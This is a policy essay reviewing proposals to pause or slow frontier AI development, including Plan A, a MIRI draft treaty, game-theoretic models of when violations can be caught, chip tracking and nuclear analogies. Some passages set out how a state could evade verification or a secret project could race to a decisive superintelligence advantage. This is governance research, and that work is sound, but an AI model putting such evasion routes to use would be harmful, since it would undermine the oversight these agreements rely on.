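Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). During the delay the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. They still work for Anthropic, so the company could presumably move them back.

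The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, is far more ambitious. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The two governments would first declare their chips and halt all new training runs while they negotiated. They would then move the chips into data centres that each could inspect, and let companies resume training below a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same rate. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, companies would have to publish their methods but keep their weights private. A joint body, the Consortium, would decide which of the published methods were too dangerous to use. Most progress would therefore come from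 adding chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that development would stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the most gifted humans, so that those systems could work on making AI safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and ban larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as that ban allows and gpt-oss-120b about five times as many, so nobody could legally train either model again from scratch. But anyone can download both, and the agreement would let people keep using existing AI.

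The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Chips would remain in use and factories could still make them, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it stops | Use of a new model in AI research for 60 to 90 days | Dangerous methods, and models above a rising ceiling | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence |
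| Chips | Supply keeps growing | Supply grows about 100-fold by 2033, under monitoring | Existing chips stay in use and production continues, under monitoring |
| Weights | Companies keep them, including the new model's | Companies keep them but do not publish them | Existing models stay in use |
| Methods | Keep improving | Companies publish them, including the banned ones | Existing methods survive, but much of the research on better ones stops |
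| Staff | Keep working on AI | Keep working on AI | Keep what they know but may not do the banned research |

Only MIRI's agreement would be strict enough, and might last long enough, for much of the staff's know-how to fade as it did in Iraq. Even then, researchers could train small models, and the code and papers would survive.

Models can also become more capable under a fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues expect better data and methods to make models trained at the limit they propose more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training.

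### The dry tinder objection

Plan A would limit what AI can do while greatly increasing the means of making it more capable. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings, so that the fire will spread much faster if it gets in.

The arithmetic starts from the plan's own assumptions. The world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in three years. One more year at that pace and six slower ones bring another 100-fold increase by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So

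speed-up = 5ⁿ

where n is the number of tenfold increases since the deal began.

| If the deal collapses in | Growth in compute since 2030 | n | Speed-up | How long a one-year explosion would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | About 100-fold | 2 | 25 times | A couple of weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000-fold | 4 | About 600 times | As little as a day |

The 2040 figure is much less certain than the 2033 figure because it depends on the fivefold gain holding through four successive tenfold increases. A slightly smaller gain each time would greatly reduce the total.

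The banned methods would be a second store of unused capability. Because companies must publish what they discover, a country that broke the deal could adopt every forbidden technique almost at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion during the 2030s. Any of them might be tempted to start one for fear that another would do so first, much as Schelling expected of disarmed states that were ready to rebuild their weapons. Davidson thinks a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

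How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI development would be without it. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, making it faster could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A's extra chips could cause one. Whitfill and colleagues assume something close to the second case, since their model rules out an explosion driven by better software alone. Plan A presents the first case as a much greater concern.

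### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A addresses this problem with a proposal it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

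Carrying out the threat would remove only part of what had built up. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* specifies that the threat covers compute added after the deal began, so each country would keep about as many chips in storage as it had before the deal. The published methods would also remain, because everyone would already have copies.

Larsen concedes that building so many data centres makes sense only if inspectors can verify what the data centres are doing, the threat to destroy them is reliable, and rapid growth brings large benefits, for example because hidden projects are a serious danger. Davidson doubts the first two conditions.

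The United States or China might not detect the other's violation in time, since an intelligence explosion might be over within days, or might not be able to destroy the other's data centres quickly enough. The country that broke the deal could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, fly in troops to defend the sites, and copy its weights and methods elsewhere before the sites were destroyed. Enforcement also gets harder with more countries. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop a European project without China's help, and China and Europe might start a project together.

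Davidson worries most that a government might choose not to carry out its threat to attack a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back so that the other will too. The same reasoning would lead China to leave American data centres alone so that the United States left China's alone, and the violation would go unpunished.

China would also have little to gain. The plan gives it about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but the two countries' stored chips are still in the pre-deal ratio of about one to ten. Destroying the data centres would therefore leave China further behind. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robot industry to prevent the United States from soon rebuilding, and Davidson estimates that this would mean losing most of the physical economy. A president facing that decision might well delay it for days, and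 by then it could be too late.

Davidson tentatively suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry, so I doubt either government would agree to it.

Davidson is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the people who proposed Plan A think that a war after it failed would be no worse than an AI-driven war without it. That seems a weak reply to Davidson's scenario, in which the plan's own data centres make the explosion faster.

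### Freezing chips and letting methods advance

Davidson's alternative reverses Plan A. Governments would ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. There would be far less unused compute to exploit if the deal collapsed, so a violation would bring a smaller, slower gain.

Limiting the supply of chips could make AI less safe. With plenty of chips, developers can make AI more capable by running very large models that reason in text people can read. If they have to get more from a fixed number of chips, they may turn to smaller models that reason in streams of numbers nobody can read, which are harder to supervise. Davidson calls this "a big deal", but notes that developers will have to learn to make such systems safe at some point anyway.

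Methods, unlike data centres, can also be copied. An employee can carry an idea to a hidden project, which might use it on a modest number of chips. Plan A publishes its methods, so hidden projects would get those too, but relying on chips gives companies less reason to invent new methods, whereas Davidson's alternative depends on inventing them. Davidson suggests better security, a preference for methods that work only at very large scale, and software designed to run badly on the chips that hidden projects are likely to have, though these measures would not stop every leak.

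The strongest argument for freezing chips first is that governments could later change course. If better methods proved too dangerous, governments could build more data centres, though this would take time. A government that started with Plan A would have to demolish valuable data centres and factories to switch the other way, and the owners would resist. Davidson leans towards freezing chips for this reason but is unsure which course is safer.

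Limits on chips also affect methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers may find it harder to run the experiments that lead to better methods if their stocks of compute grow more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies the same. A freeze on chips should therefore slow the build-up of unused methods, whereas Plan A's limits on methods don't slow the build-up of chips.

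### Does catching up cancel the time gained?

Critics of pauses argue that an overhang of unused chips or methods could let developers make up for lost time once a pause ends. Whether it does depends on how much work continues during the pause.

Anthropic might make up nearly all the time lost by delaying its next pretraining run. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a few times as many days would be a small part of six weeks.

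Amodei's waiting period does better because it interrupts the research itself, though only partly.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
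| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland. The delay can be longer than the wait, presumably because a company has to wait again after each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not even longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They point out that four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower development might bring. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the rule would apply to every small model improvement, which is stricter than what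 Amodei proposed.

In a long pause, even a very large overhang might not cancel the time gained. Suppose an intelligence explosion would have taken a year without Plan A. Chips accumulated during the pause could shorten it by at most a year, so a deal that held from 2030 to 2033 would still delay superintelligence. Davidson's objection is that people would have more years to prepare but only days or weeks to react once the explosion began. That trade is good if researchers use the extra years to learn how to control such systems, but bad if they are counting on noticing and correcting problems during the explosion.

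A pause by one country has a different weakness, because its rivals keep working. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

Other technologies offer only loose evidence about overhang. After Iran began exceeding the limits of the 2015 deal, its breakout time fell well below its pre-deal level, which looks like rapid catching up. But without the deal Iran could have started the same work years earlier, so the limits may still have delayed it. The American struggle to make Fogbank again suggests that a pause can instead erode skills. But this is most likely when people stop practising them, and neither Amodei's wait nor Plan A would stop AI researchers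 from working.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provides little evidence about overhang, though it might seem a closer parallel. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses the treaty, which capped the size of warships and their guns, including those of ships not yet built. Several signatories broke it in spirit or outright, and Japan eventually gave notice to end it. Even a burst of shipbuilding afterwards would be hard to attribute to overhang, because the signatories were by then heading towards a world war.

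### How a pause ends

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete stop mainly because it expects any deal to fail eventually. In its view, even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and it would be "better for it to happen sooner under good conditions" than later in a chaotic race. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, the last of which expired in 2026, and adds that chips and methods keep improving, so training a dangerous AI might one day need only the sort of computer a university owns. Governments could then no longer verify compliance.

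The paper accepts that a complete stop would be better if the deal were likely to last and more capable AI did little to help safety research. The best versions, according to the paper, would stop development first and resume it once the world had spent several years working out a safe way forward. Someone would then have to decide when to resume.

Finke examines that decision for a limit on training compute like MIRI's. The limit would rise in steps as countries met agreed conditions. This should also reduce the effect of an overhang, since developers could not put everything they had accumulated to use at once. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

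Finke grades possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the real risk, how easily countries could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and how well they have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
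| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed time limit is the easiest to verify, but it encourages overhang. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to resume, and governments might have to broaden the restrictions to cover those preparations. A lack of incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the restrictions might have prevented them. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause incidents on purpose.

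Progress in safety scores highest on accuracy, but experts disagree on how much progress would be enough. MIRI's draft would require an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, along with strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Finke would settle the details later, through a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the pause for two years or end it.

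Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The clause is mainly meant for cases where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest a leading data centre has been built so far is around four months, so members could respond before a new one was ready. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because past treaty withdrawals caused so much dispute. For example, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of that treaty's members still do not accept that it has left.

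Under Plan A, the data centres would already exist and the banned methods would be public. A country that withdrew could start using both as soon as its four-month notice period ended, and by Davidson's figures it might need only a couple of weeks. Four months' notice is sensible if a withdrawing country still has to build its data centres.

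## Could a violation of a pause be caught in time?

A country could stay in the agreement and secretly resume development instead of giving four months' notice that it is leaving. Other countries would then have to discover the violation and react before the violator gained an advantage they could not reverse. The time they have to do this is the response window. Its length depends mainly on how far the permitted models are from dangerous ones and how much compute the violator can use undetected.

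### A pause defined by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal borrows the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal. Governments would permit an AI model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal, these capabilities are carrying out AI research without human help and enabling biological attacks on people.

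The margin has to be wide because AI models help researchers build the next ones. A model 80 percent of the way to a dangerous capability may do no harm itself, but the last 20 percent will probably go faster than the 20 percent before it, because researchers will have better models to help them. If governments banned only the dangerous models, every developer could stop just short of building one, and a violator might finish before anyone noticed.

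By this standard, some existing models are already too capable. The author thinks AI is only one to two years from fully automating AI research, and has a "gut instinct" that governments should destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would also stop competitors from distilling those models. But the best open-weight models would remain, and the author estimates they are six to eight months behind. Destroying the closed models would therefore gain less than a year, which might not be enough to reach the target.

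Governments would probably have to limit chips as well as models, and the proposal allows them to trade one limit against the other. A weaker permitted model with twice as many chips might give about the same breakout time as a stronger model. The authority in charge could also tighten the limits later. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it could order the destruction of the best permitted model and fall back on the one below it. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, the authority could cut the number of chips anyone may hold.

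The author admits that the numbers are partly guesses. The real aim is a breakout time of at least one year, because institutions react slowly and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The author calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Aiming for three years leaves room for error, since a year would remain even if the estimate were three times too long. With the same error, an agreement that aimed for one year might leave only four months. The proposal gives no method for estimating a particular model's breakout time, so governments would have to agree on a method before they could agree on which weights to destroy.

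### Why the response window shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates a response window for a simplified case. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, both halt their AI development. The follower then secretly resumes. Its progress comes from two sources:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × remaining gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up knowledge the leader has already developed. In the main example, δ is about 10.6 percent, and diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy and depends more on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that was six months ahead.

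A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows how large this effect is:

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the progress from diffusion divided by the progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the result is 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. A follower that copied almost nothing would catch up in about six.

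Gan took both the 12-month figure and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project and set the diffusion rate to fit them, so the 12 months is not a finding of the model. Gan then uses the model to calculate how that figure changes during a pause, assuming that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two years.

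A fixed deadline for detection can therefore fail. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to find any violation within a year, and the follower starts cheating after 12 months of compliance. If inspectors discover the cheating ten months after it starts, they have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Under the same equations, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, so on this point Davidson's freeze on chips does better in the model than Plan A. Gan presents the calculation as a test that Plan A has to pass, because the plan's last pause would run for five years.

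### How much monitoring governments would pay for

A long enough window for catching a violation does not help if governments won't pay to monitor each other. Gan therefore assigns each country a value for each of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
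| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each calculation starts with the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them gets ahead unopposed. The last number is the loss from developing AI or from pausing.

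Cheating pays best if nobody notices in time. If the other country does notice, it restarts its own development, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a secret project, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so a government has no reason to cheat as long as

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

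which simplifies to

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

Compared with a race, successful cheating is better by 2.2 and cooperation is better by 1.5. The ratio of these gains measures the temptation to cheat.

Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window in which that much monitoring can still deter cheating is

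critical window = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time drops to this length 18.9 months into the pause. By month 24, deterring a violation would require 0.0667 findings a month, and both governments would rather race than pay for that.

Deterring a violation is much easier than catching one. At the start of the pause, 0.0319 findings a month are enough to deter. Monitoring at that rate would take about 31 months on average to find a secret project, and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the 12-month window. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold the chance of success to some lower level β, the monitoring rate would have to be at least

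m ≥ ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ w

and its cost would exceed what governments will pay at an earlier date. Month 18.9 is therefore too optimistic for anyone who wants violations caught as well as discouraged.

### Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and closer rivals

The end date shifts considerably when Gan changes the price of monitoring or adds a delay between discovering a violation and restarting development.

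| Price of monitoring | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the main example | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the main example | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

If monitoring were half the price and had no delay, the length of the pause would be the limit. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a violator who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before it ended. If monitoring cost double, the agreement could not begin, because deterrence would be too expensive even with a 12-month window.

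In the main example, each month that a government hesitates shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could avoid some of that delay by deciding before they sign how they would respond to a violation.

Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Gan also considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research. Such an agreement would make cooperation less risky and so more valuable, and governments would keep paying for monitoring until month 25.5.

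There is less time to catch a violation when rivals are closely matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could never start at the standard price, but it could at half that price. Between countries with equally capable AI, any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, so the prospects for an agreement depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if it is six months, an agreement is never possible.

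Plan A would narrow the gap in compute between China and the United States. That may be necessary to get China to sign, but in Gan's model it would leave the United States less time to respond to a violation.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan does not offer the dates as forecasts, and says the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes to such inputs can change the results a lot. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of 50 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

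The chances of catastrophe in the game are also lower than those in the AI Futures Project scenario that supplied the timings. With that scenario's risks, an agreement would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. If the scenario's risk of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, governments would fear a race less and would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

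The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although by its own figures an overtaken leader can still finish first. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader notices nothing for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader after a year. The leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The violation matters only if the follower can do something with its temporary lead, such as use it against the leader before either country finishes.

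Gan also assumes that every reported violation is real and public. A false alarm might restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, and governments that feared this would probably wait for better evidence, using up part of the window.

The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates. In every variant Gan tried that had a window, the window was shorter after two years than at the start.

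### How large a secret project could be

In Gan's analysis, the follower benefits from all the growth in its country's compute while it cheats. But a government with inspectors in its declared data centres would have to rely on chips it had not declared. The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how many such chips there might be under Plan A.

The group considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates with 80 percent probability that such an effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. In the scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

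A secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The group estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would reach the top milestone, AI better than human experts in every field, before 2040 without being detected. It estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal will collapse or weaken badly by then. On these figures, governments have more reason to worry about an open breakdown, and the chips and methods that would then be available, than about a hidden laboratory.

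According to Astral Codex Ten, governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This estimate is one reason Plan A is supposed to finish its work by 2040.

A decade is much longer than Gan's 12 months, mainly because the two projects have different goals. Gan's follower only has to match a leader that has stopped, and makes most of its progress by copying. The AI Futures Project's violator has to go well beyond any permitted model. The violator's supply of chips would also hardly grow if inspectors tracked all the new ones. The response window for a truly hidden project might therefore shrink more slowly than Gan calculates, and Gan's faster rate would apply mainly to a country that found a way to misuse its declared data centres.

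The estimate depends on compute remaining the main obstacle. A secret project that discovered a far more efficient design, perhaps one closer to a human brain, could do much more with the same chips. The AI Futures Project replies that such leaps have been rare, and that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The group also admits that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain. In its estimate, the group assumes that the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and it says a later start would make secret projects much more worrying.

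### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work of catching violations into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, that new chips go only to those data centres, and that nobody is hiding existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Monitored sites are the easiest to check, because inspectors who cannot tell what a group of chips is doing can insist that it be switched off. New chips are also fairly easy to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the special memory they need. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible at present. If governments tracked everything that left the known factories, they would only have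 to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

Those chips are hard to account for from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but would still leave about a million chips unexplained. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden site and doesn't imply that one exists. Many chips whose owners are known have also not been located. The data centres Epoch AI has found hold only 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large ones.

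How well a search works depends on the size of the site and on whether its owner is trying to hide it.

| Size of site | If nobody is hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 100,000 H100-equivalents | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| Well below 10,000 | Detection becomes much less reliable | Less reliable still |

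Even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold only a small fraction of a leading company's compute. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so the sites that inspectors have to find will get smaller. Nobody could enforce MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities by searching for buildings, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on sales records and informants.

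Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is based on a single study that used public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The two researchers also reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones.

### Six ways to check compliance

Verification means confirming what another party has done. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that, for AI, inspectors should do this without exposing a developer's secrets or weakening its security. This is difficult because the evidence inspectors want, such as model weights, code and training data, is what a rival would most like to steal.

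*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

| Approach | How it would work | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but secure versions need more research and some chips may need replacing |
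| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips do, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work | Needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better tests for faked records |
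| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have reasons to do so | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | In use already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

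The approaches are most useful in combination, because a violator would then have to fool the sensors, keep the staff quiet and produce convincing records. But even excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a country can do the forbidden work somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but few of these solutions exist as working equipment. They expect that states could get around the three technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. Astral Codex Ten, whose author had recently recommended grants for organisations developing the equipment, estimated in July 2026 that it would take one to two years to get ready. A working device would still need testing against deliberate attacks, because governments would have strong reasons to try to defeat it.

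All six approaches are for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those that run thousands of advanced chips for several months. Limits on research are harder to verify because an experiment may need far fewer chips, or only a few people with an idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 ways to check compliance with such limits, including ways to identify secret projects and to monitor organisations that are especially likely to do forbidden work. The ranking is based on an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, including loss of privacy.

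An agreement signed before the equipment is ready would at first have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. If those did not give enough assurance, governments could follow the rule in MIRI's draft and keep the chips switched off, while inspectors confirm they stay off. This would be expensive for the owners, but checking that a chip is off is much simpler than checking what it is computing.

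## Where does the nuclear comparison hold and where does it fail?

Plans to verify an AI pause, like other proposals for governing AI, borrow many of their methods from nuclear inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison works best for the industrial equipment that produces a dangerous capability and worst for the finished product, because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

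### Chips, centrifuges and uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium. Both require an input that is hard to produce and a long, expensive process that outsiders could monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue for an international AI agency, which governments could strengthen through their control of the chip supply.

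The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than its nuclear counterpart. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, tries to control dual-use goods, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. But border guards would find chips harder to detect than nuclear material, because chips are not radioactive.

Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is where the processing happens. When breakout time is applied to AI, chips, like centrifuges, determine how fast a country can work, and the models it already has determine how much work remains, as Iran's stock of enriched uranium did. Iran could reduce that stock by shipping uranium abroad, but a country that sends a copy of a model abroad still has the original.

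Civilian and military users share equipment in both the nuclear field and AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the nuclear field still has a clear line between peaceful and military use, since power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessed plutonium. They overstate how clear that line is, as Japan reprocesses fuel for its power industry and the American navy runs reactors on highly enriched uranium. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which narrows down what the uranium is for. An AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and inspectors have no comparable measurement for a general-purpose model.

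### Copies, falling costs and AI that builds AI

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. A state that obtains a bomb design, as Libya did, still needs the material and the skill to use it. Someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants, with models that spread cheaply after release.

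Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material to worry about. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the IAEA can use physics to define a "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium in advance. Nobody can define a dangerous quantity of compute in the same way, because data, training methods and model design also affect what a model can do.

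Any such quantity would also keep falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines a world where bombs need less and less uranium. Governments could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks that trying to keep everyone from getting a fixed AI capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, would likewise require monitoring more and more people. Chip controls are more realistic when they aim to limit who can build the most advanced models, which still need enormous computing clusters.

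For a fixed capability, Toner would treat the time between the best models gaining it and widely available models gaining it as an "adaptation buffer". Governments would use that time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. The Iran deal also gave governments time, but they meant to use it to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Toner expects the AI capability to spread anyway and wants society to be ready when it does.

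The September 2026 proposal for a pause based on breakout time points out that AI helps to build better AI, whereas a bomb does not help to build bombs. Enriching uranium gets a state closer to a bomb but does not make its centrifuges run faster. A better AI model leaves researchers with less work to do and also helps them do it faster.

The starting points differ too. Iran had no bomb when it accepted limits on its centrifuges, while an AI agreement would begin with about 20 million leading AI chips already in the world, many in unknown places.

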